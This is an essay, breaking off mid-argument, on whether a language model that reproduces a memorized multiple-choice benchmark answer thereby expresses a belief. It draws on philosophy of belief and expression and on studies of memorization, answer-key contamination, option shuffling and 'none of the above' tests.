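# Whether Reproducing a Memorized Answer Expresses Belief in What It Says

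## What it is to express a belief, and what it is to memorize an answer

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train these programs on vast collections of writing that often include test questions with their answers. When someone later asks the model one of these questions, it can output the right letter or number because it followed the question in the training text. Whether such an output expresses a belief is partly a question about models and partly an older question about people, who can recite correct answers without understanding them. Philosophers of mind and language drew most of the relevant distinctions with people in mind.

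*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for models. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The options are (A) appeal to ignorance, (B) double negative, (C) equivocation and (D) burden of proof, and the key gives A. Suppose three speakers answer it. A logic teacher recognises the mistake, remembers its name and answers A. A pupil who has never studied logic answers A because he got hold of the key last night and learned that this item goes with A. A language model whose training text contained the item and its key also outputs A. An examiner who saw only the answers would give all three full marks.

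The teacher relies on memory, as the others do. Nwadike and colleagues point out that nobody can derive the name of a fallacy from the question without having come across the term before. Any difference between the teacher and the pupil must therefore lie in what each of them remembers and what they can do with it.

### Strings, sentences and propositions

The three speakers produce the same answer string, which is the sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, numerals, punctuation marks) that makes up an answer, regardless of its meaning. A sentence is a string with a meaning given by the rules of a language. The letters g-i-f-t mean "present" in English and "poison" in German. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. It is true or false, and it can be expressed equally well in other words or other languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the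 example of Galileo, who presumably said in Italian that the earth moves. An English speaker who says so today uses different words but shares his belief.

The answer "A" is not a sentence, but given the question and the conventions of the test, it stands for a proposition, in this case that treating a lack of evidence as proof is the fallacy of appeal to ignorance.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. People believe many falsehoods, but nobody can know a falsehood, so knowledge is a stricter notion than belief. Philosophers usually take knowledge to include belief, though that link is open to challenge. The pupil does believe that "A" is the accepted answer, but that is a belief about the string, and he can hold it without any idea what an appeal to ignorance is.

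### How a model comes to repeat an answer

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how a language model works. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises each list based on the tokens before it, and the model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It selects a fairly probable one, adds it to the prompt and repeats the computation. In training, the prompt is existing text, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

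The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. For a prompt p and a continuation of tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

For the answer "A", the product has a single factor. If the same question and key appear many times in the training text, each appearance pushes the weights towards the same next token, until the model reproduces it reliably. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that memorization grows log-linearly with the number of duplicates, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, so each tenfold increase in one of these adds roughly the same amount. Replications on other models clearly confirmed the effect of size, but their results for duplicates were less consistent. Memorization can also occur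 without repetition. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) includes k-eidetic memorization, the reproduction of a string that occurs in no more than k training examples.

A memorized answer, then, is an answer string that a model produces because the string followed the same or nearly the same prompt in training. The word "because" carries a good deal here. A strong model might have said "A" anyway, having picked up the names of the fallacies from textbooks. Zhang and colleagues proposed a way of making the word precise in 2023, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates. For a training example x:

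mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Suppose models trained with the fallacy item answer it correctly 95 percent of the time. If models trained without it manage 30 percent, little better than guessing among four options, the score is 0.65 and the item's presence explains most of the success. If they manage 90 percent, the score is 0.05 and the leaked item hardly mattered. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts only recall beyond the best that learning the language in general would allow. A string's score on this measure never exceeds its counterfactual score.

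Memorization is hard to establish from a short answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They prompted it with 50-token openings from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training text and checked whether it continued them word for word. To measure how often matches occur without memorization, they repeated the test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model matched 7.54 percent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be expected from predictable text alone. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. A one-token answer is much shorter than either, so a correct "A" does not show that the model memorized the item,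 let alone that it believes the answer.

Remembering a fact is different from remembering a string. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call it verbatim memorization when a model reproduces a training sequence exactly, and factual memorization when it can give the content in quite different words. They invented events, generated news stories, blog posts and other documents about them, trained models on the documents, and then asked questions about facts that appeared nowhere else. Training improved the models' answers. It improved them least when the training text was a structured list of the facts, and more when the facts appeared in varied documents, which is the opposite of what one might expect if a fact were just a short string to store. (Some of their results suggest that the models were picking up the general run of the invented material rather than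 individual facts, so the transfer may be less impressive than it looks.)

Nwadike and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They define memorization as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which typically survives only small changes in wording, and use "comprehension" for recall that withstands paraphrase. That label could mislead, because they define comprehension as association between tokens. A model could have that without grasping a proposition in the philosopher's sense, which means understanding it well enough to believe, doubt or deny it.

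### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, but whether bare reproduction expresses a belief doesn't depend on which of them is right. In bare reproduction, the model outputs "A" after a question in one particular wording and does nothing else that bears on whether it believes the answer.

Representationalists hold that to believe that p is to have a representation of p stored in the mind and playing a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that the representation must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. The entry imagines a robot that stores, in its machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. Asked which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence and works out an answer from it and other stored sentences. It has to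 do this because the question and the stored sentence are worded differently. A model that only reproduces "A" also stores something, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it uses what it stores in this way.

A representationalist could still grant that the model represents something. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the sceptical charge that language models merely memorize, and reply that its force depends on what representation requires. Memorization is no obstacle if a state represents the world simply by carrying information about it, but it may rule out representation if that takes a robust model of the world or familiar human kinds of reasoning. Even if the model meets the easier standard, that doesn't show it has beliefs. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them away from oxygen-rich surface water. The philosopher Fred Dretske analysed representation in terms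 of such systems, but denied that the bacteria have beliefs.

For dispositionalists, a belief is a pattern in what someone would do, think or feel. A person who believes that p tends to assent to p, to be surprised if p turns out false, to accept q on seeing that p implies q, and to rely on p when making plans. The teacher fits this pattern, since she would object if the key gave C and would spot the fallacy in a newspaper column. The pupil has only the disposition to assent, and barely that, since it is supposed to hold for someone who understands the words. Merely reproducing an answer is therefore not enough for belief. But on this view it doesn't matter what goes on inside the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. A dispositionalist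 would credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines whatever is in his head. By the same reasoning, a model with the full pattern of dispositions would believe that p even if its training text had contained the answer a thousand times.

Interpretationists start from an observer trying to make sense of behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's version, a system believes that p if attributing that belief, together with other beliefs and desires, captures a pattern in its behaviour that a physical or engineering description would obscure with detail. An interpreter who credits the pupil with the belief about fallacies will expect him to switch to "B" if the examiner swaps the first two options. He will actually keep saying "A", so it is better to credit him only with a belief about the answer key. For the bare reproducer, even the belief about the key seems idle, since the observer can predict the output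 from the training text without attributing any belief. When a system does more than reproduce text, there may be no settled verdict. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, both allow that incompatible interpretations can fit equally well, and then there may be no fact about which is right.

So a representationalist, a dispositionalist and an interpretationist can all refuse to infer belief from the letter alone, and we don't need to choose a theory of belief first. They would disagree about whether a model believed p if it behaved just like the teacher but had nothing inside it resembling a stored representation of p.

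### The causal condition on expression

Following Wilfrid Sellars, Bar-On's *Expression and Meaning* distinguishes the sense in which a sentence expresses something from the sense in which an agent does. "It is raining" and "Es regnet" express the same proposition because of the rules of English and German, no matter who utters them. An agent expresses a state of mind by doing something, with or without language. A dog that comes over to lick its owner, for example, expresses affection. The letter "A" on an answer sheet expresses a proposition as a sentence does, but this does not show that whoever or whatever put it there expresses a belief.

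For an output to express a belief, the belief must also be connected to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent, Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and tells a daughter so days later, during a video about molluscs. Kai's belief helps explain the remark. Now suppose the pupil takes a logic course, comes to understand the fallacy, and sits the same test a year later. He recognises the item and writes "A" from his memory of the stolen key, without reading the options. He believes the proposition his answer encodes, but that belief played no part in producing the answer.

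As Schroeder (2008) notes in *Expression for Expressivists*, an utterance expresses a belief only if the belief causes it in the right way. A man's belief that his house is haunted might keep him awake until, exhausted, he reads aloud from a card in a language he doesn't know, and the card happens to say that his house is haunted. His belief helped cause the utterance, but he hasn't expressed it.

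Schroeder rejects the causal account for his own purposes. If expressing a belief requires having it, liars don't express the beliefs their sentences would normally convey, yet a lie says the same thing as the matching sincere assertion. The causal account therefore fails for the expressivists in ethics whom Schroeder discusses, because they think sentences get their content from the states of mind they express. This objection doesn't apply if the conventions of the language or the test already fix what the string says, and expression is a separate matter of why the speaker produced it. On Allan Gibbard's rival account, a speaker expresses the state of mind he intends the audience to think he is in. A liar then does express a belief he lacks, so an expressed belief is no evidence that the speaker has it. The causal sense is therefore the relevant one for whether a memorized answer reveals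 a belief. In that sense, to express the belief that p is to produce an output that says that p, partly because one believes that p.

### The argument from memorization

With these distinctions in place, the case against reading belief off a memorized answer is short.

1. An answer string expresses the belief that p only if the speaker believes that p and that belief helps to explain the output.
2. Believing that p requires grasping p.
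3. A speaker or a model can reproduce a memorized string that encodes p without grasping p.

Therefore, the reproduction of such a string does not by itself show that the speaker or the model believes that p.

The first premise follows from the causal sense of expression. The motivation for the second is that believing, doubting and denying are different attitudes to the same proposition, and someone with no grasp of the proposition seems to have nothing to take an attitude towards. Gottlob Frege spoke of people grasping propositions, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galileo expresses his belief only if he understands what he says. It is less clear how much grasp is enough. People seem to believe things about quarks or arthritis while understanding them poorly and leaving the details to experts. If the threshold for grasp were very low, the second premise would be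 easy to accept but the third would be harder to apply, since even the pupil knows that he is dealing with the name of a mistake in argument.

The third premise needs only one clear case. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a person who knows no French and pronounces French sentences phonetically. This person has many beliefs, but nobody would think those sentences express them. The example also shows that the argument doesn't depend on denying that machines have minds. A model could have beliefs about many things and still output "A" without expressing any of them, just as the speaker does with the French sentences.

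The evidence from models is more indirect, because researchers have to infer whether a model grasps an answer from what it can do with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when invented documents made up half or all of each training batch, instead of 5 percent, the models appeared only to memorize the text verbatim, with no period in which they generalized. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early in training, the network got every sum in its training set right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Much later, it acquired a general method and answered the new sums too. Its early correct answers came from stored pairs of questions and answers, without a working method of addition, so they give no reason to think the network grasped addition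 at that stage. Whether it did later is a separate question.

A memorized answer can still be accompanied by belief. Most adults learned "seven eights are fifty-six" as a jingle and repeat it on cue without calculating, and they also believe that seven times eight is fifty-six. The jingle is plausibly even how they retain the belief. The argument above would rule out belief in every case only if it had a much stronger third premise, that whoever reproduces a string from memory fails to grasp what it encodes, and the jingle example shows that this premise is false.

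Models might be in the same position as the pupil. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that verbatim and factual memorization can occur together, and a model that has seen the MMLU item has probably also seen textbook chapters on the appeal to ignorance. A high counterfactual score would show that the leaked item made a large difference to the model's accuracy, but not that the model learned nothing about the proposition from other sources. Similarly, the stolen key explains why the pupil wrote "A" the second time, but it doesn't show that his logic course taught him nothing. To find out whether it did, the examiner would have to ask him something that isn't on the key.

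## What a bare letter or number says

Like the "A" in the fallacy item, the letter B encodes a proposition only together with a question and a list of options, and a different list can change the proposition. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses an anatomy item that asks which of these is not a connective tissue: (A) ligaments, (B) muscle, (C) blood or (D) cartilage. "B" encodes the true proposition that muscle is not a connective tissue. If the options are reordered as cartilage, blood, muscle, ligaments, "B" encodes the false proposition that blood is not a connective tissue.

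A numeral on its own means slightly more than a letter does, since "7" stands for a number wherever it occurs. But "7" isn't true or false either until a question specifies what there are seven of. Whether the system that produced the string represents anything, and what, is a separate question.

### Four things a "B" could represent

The system might represent the fact about tissues. It would then be wrong if muscle turned out to be a connective tissue, regardless of any facts about exams.

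The letter "B" might instead represent that the accepted answer to this item is B. The accepted answer can differ from the anatomically correct one. If the examiners misprint their key and list C, a pupil who steals the key and writes "C" is right about the accepted answer, even though blood is a connective tissue, which is option B.

A language model that answers "B" might represent only that "B" comes next in the text. Developers train models to predict text whether or not it is correct. If the prompt is a page from a weak student's anatomy exam, the most likely next letter could be "D". A model that output "D" would then predict the page correctly but give an answer that is wrong both anatomically and according to the answer key.

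Finally, there may be nothing in the system that could be true or false. The question might trigger the letter as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. A kick can be inconvenient, but it can't be mistaken. (If carrying information is enough for representation, even a trigger of this kind might represent something.)

These descriptions can hold together: a biology teacher who has seen the key represents both the fact and the accepted answer.

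### Changing the item

Comparing two imaginary systems shows how to test the differences. A content reader works out which option is right and then gives its letter. A key memorizer has stored only a link from this question to "B". The table shows what each would output for four versions of the anatomy item.

| Version of the item | Content reader | Key memorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Original order: ligaments, muscle, blood, cartilage | B | B |
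| Shuffled order: cartilage, blood, muscle, ligaments | C | B |
| Four identical options: muscle, muscle, muscle, muscle | No reason to prefer any letter; "B" about one time in four | B |
| Four blank options | No reason to prefer any letter; "B" about one time in four | B |

Benchmarks normally use the original order, which doesn't distinguish the two systems. The other versions do if the question alone triggers the memorizer's letter. If the letter is instead linked to the whole item, including the options, a shuffled or blank list may not trigger it, and then the output is unpredictable.

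A system that outputs "B" all four times isn't tracking the tissues. It could still be representing the accepted answer, predicting the next token or just reacting to the question, because each of these produces the same four Bs. An experimenter would have to vary something else, such as the key or the surrounding text, to tell them apart.

The same approach works for a number. One problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reprint it as an example of a problem a model could recite. The number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power if it equals some whole number raised to the power n. That whole number must be a power of 2, say 2ᵏ, so k × n = 24 and n must divide 24. The divisors greater than 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. If the question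 is changed to 2³⁶, the divisors are 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 36, so the answer is 8. Someone who works out both versions answers 7 and then 8, while a memorizer who answers the second version at all repeats 7.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the general reasoning behind such edits. A system that relies on recall should keep its old answer when a small edit changes the meaning, and may lose it when a paraphrase preserves the meaning. For example, "How many whole numbers greater than 1 divide 24 exactly?" shares few words with the original problem but has the same answer. A small edit to the problem should also change the correct answer. An experimenter who changed the exponent from 24 to 30 would learn nothing from a repeated "7", because 30 also has seven divisors greater than 1.

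Riddles provide some evidence that real models get stuck in this way. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares nine models on well-known riddles and on versions altered so that the stock answer no longer applies. To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle's words and checked how closely it continued the original. With each standard deviation of extra memorization, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43 percent on the originals and fell by 24 percent on the altered versions. This is a correlation, and the best-known riddles may be harder to alter cleanly, but it is what we would expect if models gave a stored answer when the question no longer called for it.

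### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Shuffling the options of real benchmarks gives mixed results. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks, first in the original order and then with the options rearranged. Its accuracy fell by 27 to 45 percentage points. It chose the same content in both orders only modestly more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. By contrast, *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models, one of them DeepSeek V3, by less than a point. (A flat average can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions.)

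GPT-4o-mini's results look like those of a model that memorized the answer key, but a general preference for certain positions would have much the same effect. A model can fail the shuffle test without having stored any key. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) found sensitivity to order without signs of memorization. On a multiple-choice task about images, open-weight models did no better with the dataset's original order than with random ones. The share of items they got right only in the original order nearly equalled the share they got right only in the shuffled orders. But the fine-tuned models changed their answers across three random orders on 20 to 34 percent of the samples.

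*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) offers an example in which the cause is clearer. It describes a search for altered ways of running a model's layers that would correct its wrong answers on a harder version of MMLU. The successful arrangements scored 94.2 percent when rerun on the same questions with the options in the same order. Many of them failed when the options were reordered, because the search had selected for the right letter and in many cases had found only that.

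A system that picks the right content can still output the wrong letter, because it also has to link the chosen option to its label, a step researchers call symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this step with questions that contain their own answers, such as what colour corn is, given that corn is yellow. Every model they tested could produce the word "yellow" without error, but some did badly when they had to give the letter beside it, so those errors came from the lettered format. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, two models sometimes favoured the usual A, B, C and D internally at first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers.

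Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both fairly small models. They used 2,365 school-level science questions with four options each, and a version of the colour task. They recorded the model's internal activity at chosen points in the prompt and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the winning option from that activity. In the middle layers, the probes could already do this at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the position just before the letter, they succeeded only in later layers.

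In an ordinary list, the second option is also option B, so a probe might be detecting either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters at random, kept the option texts in place, and applied the same probes without retraining them. At the line break after the options, the probes could still find the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they could find the letter but not the position. If muscle stayed second in the anatomy item but was now labeled D, the model would first represent something like "the second one" and only later "D".

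A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers run a model on two prompts with different correct answers, copy some of the internal activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the first answer comes back. This is activation patching. Wong and colleagues measured its effect as follows:

faithfulness = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

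Each score is the model's raw preference for the letter that is correct in the first, "clean" prompt. The "corrupted" prompt is an altered version, and the "patched" run uses that altered prompt with activity copied in. A result of 0 means that copying made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Copying the part of the activity that the winner probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the options. The effect rose steeply to above 1 at the opening bracket just before the letter.

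Patching at the line break after each option gave less clear results. The researchers copied a single dimension of activity, the one their probe had associated with an option's being correct, and matched options across the two prompts by either letter or text. When the letters had moved, matching by letter scored 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen, while matching by text scored −0.01 and 0.05. Something tied to the letter therefore seems to matter even at this early point. Copying all of the activity and matching by text did work, scoring 1.02 and 0.76, so the same states evidently carry content too. "Content first, letter later" fairly summarizes what the probes detect, but the causal evidence for a first stage that involves only content is weaker.

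The study did not examine memorized keys. A key memorizer may skip the first stage, selecting an option, and go directly from the question to "B", but this is an inference from how the models handled other questions. A model that has seen the leaked anatomy item might have retained the word "muscle" instead of the letter. It could then select that option, bind it to whatever letter it now carries, and pass the shuffle test. Selecting an option also does not amount to believing anything about it, since the winning option in the colour task is just a word from the question.

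### Prompts that only a memorizer could answer

When the options are identical or blank, a model can't choose between them by content. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way, LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. They took questions from three benchmarks and gave the models four copies of the right answer, four empty options or no options, along with a few worked examples to show the format. Only a model that had memorized the answer keys should score much higher than it would by always giving the benchmark's most common letter. The models beat that baseline only once, and barely.

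The negative result covers a narrow kind of memorization. Balepur and colleagues point out that their prompts would miss memorization in a model whose developers had shuffled the options before training on the test. The prompts would also miss a memorized letter that the model gives only when shown the complete original item. The models tested are now several generations old.

The same four models did much better when they saw the options without the question. They beat the most-common-letter score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Stored keys didn't seem to explain this, so the models were probably using information in the options themselves. In the anatomy item, a test-taker who saw only ligaments, muscle, blood and cartilage might notice that three are connective tissues and guess that the question asks for the odd one out.

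Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that newer models sometimes work out a missing question from its answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, when it saw only the options. They also read the reasoning that three models wrote before answering and found attempts to reconstruct the question. On ARC, the reconstruction matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time when the answer was right and 9 percent when it was wrong. They could not rule out leaked questions, although no reconstruction matched an original word for word. A right letter can therefore come from knowledge of the subject and of how examiners write questions, even when the system has neither seen the question nor stored the answer key.

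Another approach is to test whether the item's text is familiar to the model. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that was not trained on the item should assign these orders about equal probability, while a model that was trained on it should assign the printed order the highest. Ni and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on 500 MMLU items and used this test to distinguish them from 500 others. The test classified 71 percent correctly after one pass through the items and 90.9 percent after ten. When they assumed that the training order was unknown, they had to look for any one order with an unusually high probability. Accuracy was then at most 52 percent after one pass, close to chance, and about 80 percent after ten.

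False alarms are a problem even when the printed order is known. If all 24 orders were equally likely to rank first, the test would wrongly flag about one unseen item in 24. The precision and recall that Ni and colleagues report after one pass imply a false alarm rate of about one in five. Some of the "unseen" items may have been in the model's original training data. Other items have options with a natural order, such as numbers from small to large, which a model might favour without having seen the item.

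Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) later compared detection methods in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. For each model, they took 600 questions it had initially got wrong and trained it on half of them. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of leaked items a method detects with the share of flagged items that were in fact leaked. The option-order test scored between 78 and 96 out of 100. A rival method, which checks whether the model can reproduce the text of the options, scored between 82 and 100.

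These methods can show that a model has seen an item before, but not why it outputs "B". Finding the printed order familiar doesn't rule out knowing the answer, since the teacher who wrote last year's exam would also find it familiar.

### Taking the right answer away

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to break the link between a question and its remembered answer by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. In the anatomy item, this would replace "muscle", and a test-taker would have to recognise that ligaments, blood and cartilage are all connective tissues.

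Every model lost accuracy, from 10 percent of its original score for DeepSeek-R1-70B to 92.5 percent for Leniachat-Gemma-2B, a small model that fell from 0.40 to 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the study, dropped from 0.86 to 0.40 on the English MMLU. Several models did worse than random guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest losses were probably answering from memory.

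However, their substitution can't detect a system that has memorized only the letter. If the new option takes the old one's place, "B" is still correct, and the system gets full marks. At most, the substitution can reveal reliance on the remembered words of the answer.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" also makes items harder, for people as well as models. In *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, Klapproth (2025) randomly assigned 128 students to versions of a test of political and historical knowledge. Students given ordinary options got 75 percent of the items right, while those given a version in which "none of the above" was the correct answer to 20 of the 30 items got 49 percent. These students had presumably not memorized the answer key. Klapproth cites an explanation from earlier research that people can recognize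 the right answer when it is listed but have to recall it when it is missing. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* also finds, in a formal analysis of idealized tests, that the modified items are harder than regular items with equivalent content.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the least bad one. If muscle is removed from the options, such a model might choose blood, an atypical connective tissue. Sometimes this procedure would be correct. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) note in *WiCkeD* that some questions ask for the best of several acceptable answers, so removing the best one makes the runner-up correct. They estimate that about a fifth of MMLU questions are of this kind.

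Faulty items don't account for the whole effect, though. Elhady and colleagues left "best answer" questions unchanged and replaced a randomly chosen option in the others. The 18 models still lost 12.1 points on average. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check 100 modified medical questions and kept the 68 for which "none of the other answers" was correct. Six models lost between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points on those 68 questions.

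Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, provide evidence that models often have the relevant knowledge when they answer incorrectly. Across 28 models, accuracy fell by 30 to 50 percent when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but hardly changed when it was one of the wrong options. The loss was 18 percent in college mathematics, where a solver can calculate the answer and see that it is missing, and 66 percent in business ethics. After the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option, its accuracy when that option was correct rose from 28.5 to 57.7 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. This suggests that the model's difficulty was largely with the format. However, part of the gain may have come simply from choosing "none of the above" more often, since the model got worse at questions where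 that option was wrong.

The strongest evidence for the difficulty objection comes from Sánchez Salido and colleagues' own data. They tested models on MMLU and on a university entrance exam that had never been made public. The average drop was 57 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on the unpublished exam, and both the 10 percent and the 92.5 percent figures come from the unpublished exam. Leaked answers can hardly explain drops on questions the models are unlikely to have seen. Leakage might explain the seven-point difference, although the two exams also differ in subject matter and difficulty. A large drop is therefore poor evidence that a particular model had memorized the answers.

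Passing the test doesn't prove understanding either. A pupil who has learned only that the answer to the anatomy item is the word "muscle" will pass by choosing "none of the other answers" when "muscle" isn't listed.

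## Accepting a sentence without understanding it

A whole sentence looks like better evidence of belief than an answer letter. If the pupil with the stolen key wrote out "Treating a lack of evidence as proof is an appeal to ignorance" and seemed to mean it, most people would take him to believe it. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, stated the assumption behind this inference and called it the disquotational principle. According to the principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to "p" after reflection believes that p, where "p" is any standard English sentence that is unambiguous and contains no words like "you". Such words are excluded because someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that the reader of Kripke's article is wonderful. A similar principle covers sincere assertion, which is closer to what a test-taker does.

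Kripke thinks the principle is self-evident when taken in the intended sense, and it is hard to deny. But much depends on its conditions.

He requires sincerity in order to exclude lying, acting and irony. The pupil wants marks and would copy the key even if he suspected that the examiners had their logic wrong, so his copying is not sincere assent to anything about fallacies. But if he trusted the examiners a little more, he could assent sincerely, because he would think the sentence was true. The requirement of reflection doesn't exclude him either. It is meant to rule out inattention and momentary confusion about one's own words, whereas the pupil never learned the term and can't learn it by thinking harder.

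The remaining requirement is that he be a normal speaker. Kripke means someone who uses every word in the sentence in a standard way, and so uses the sentence to mean what a normal speaker should mean by it. A man who says "Cicero was bald" about his dog fails this condition. So does a pupil who thinks that appealing to ignorance means flattering an uneducated audience. It is less clear whether a pupil fails it if he has no view about what the phrase means and uses it only because the key does. For the name "London", Kripke requires that the speaker satisfy the normal criteria for using it as a name of London. In the cases below, philosophers mainly dispute how demanding such criteria are.

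Judging from text, a fluent language model seems to use most words in standard ways. Its sincerity is harder to establish. People assent sincerely when their assent reflects what they take to be true, so an observer who doubts that a model takes anything to be true can't start by establishing that it is sincere. We presume that people are sincere and watch for signs of lying or joking. There is some reason not to presume this of a model, which may give the wrong letter when continuing a weak student's multiple-choice exam. This resembles acting, though it isn't lying. A model that outputs "A" as its next token also does nothing that resembles reflecting on the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering comes closer.

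The disquotational principle therefore can't settle whether the pupil or the model believes anything about fallacies. It supports inferring belief from assent only if the speaker already uses the sentence with its standard meaning, and whether the pupil or the model does so is in dispute.

Kripke stated the principle to raise a puzzle. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about London and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours without ever translating, and assents to "London is not pretty". He never realises that this is the city he heard about in French. By the French and English versions of the principle, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, though he has made no mistake in logic. Kripke also gives a stronger version, on which a speaker who isn't reticent and isn't disposed to assent to "p"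 lacks the belief that p. On that version, Pierre both has and lacks the belief that London is pretty. A speaker can accept a proposition in one wording and reject it in another while understanding both well enough to count as a normal speaker of each language. If a model does the same, the inconsistency alone doesn't prove that it understood neither wording.

### Believing that a sentence is true

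Suppose a friend who is never wrong hands Anna a sealed envelope and tells her that the sentence inside is true. The sentence is "Blood is a connective tissue." Anna now believes, with good reason, that the sentence in the envelope is true, but she doesn't believe that blood is a connective tissue and might well deny it if asked.

To get from one belief to the other, she would have to reason like this:

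1. The sentence on the card is true.
2. The sentence on the card is true if and only if blood is a connective tissue.
3. Therefore, blood is a connective tissue.

Anna has only the first of the two beliefs. Opening the envelope gives her the second only if she can understand what the card says. If the card were in Czech and she knew no Czech, she would have the exact wording but be no closer to the conclusion. The second belief requires understanding because no one can believe that the sentence is true just in case blood is a connective tissue without being able to think that blood is a connective tissue. Fluent readers form this belief so quickly that the two feel like one.

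Different evidence also bears on each belief. The pupil who believes only that the key is right will change his answer if he learns that a classmate forged the key, but not if he hears a lecture on bad arguments. The logic teacher will ignore the forgery but would reconsider if she found that logicians used the term for something else.

The envelope is an easy case because Anna knows nothing of what the card says. Cases are harder when the speaker understands most of a sentence. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield imagines a diner who knows no Czech, reads a Czech menu and announces that he will have "kachna" (duck) for lunch. He could plausibly be described as having decided to have duck, or as having decided only to have whatever the menu calls "kachna". People are at some time in the diner's position with most of what they learn from teachers, doctors and books.

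### Arthritis in the thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) gives the best-known argument that people can believe what they only partly understand. In its example, a man has had arthritis for years. He thinks that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that there are various kinds, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

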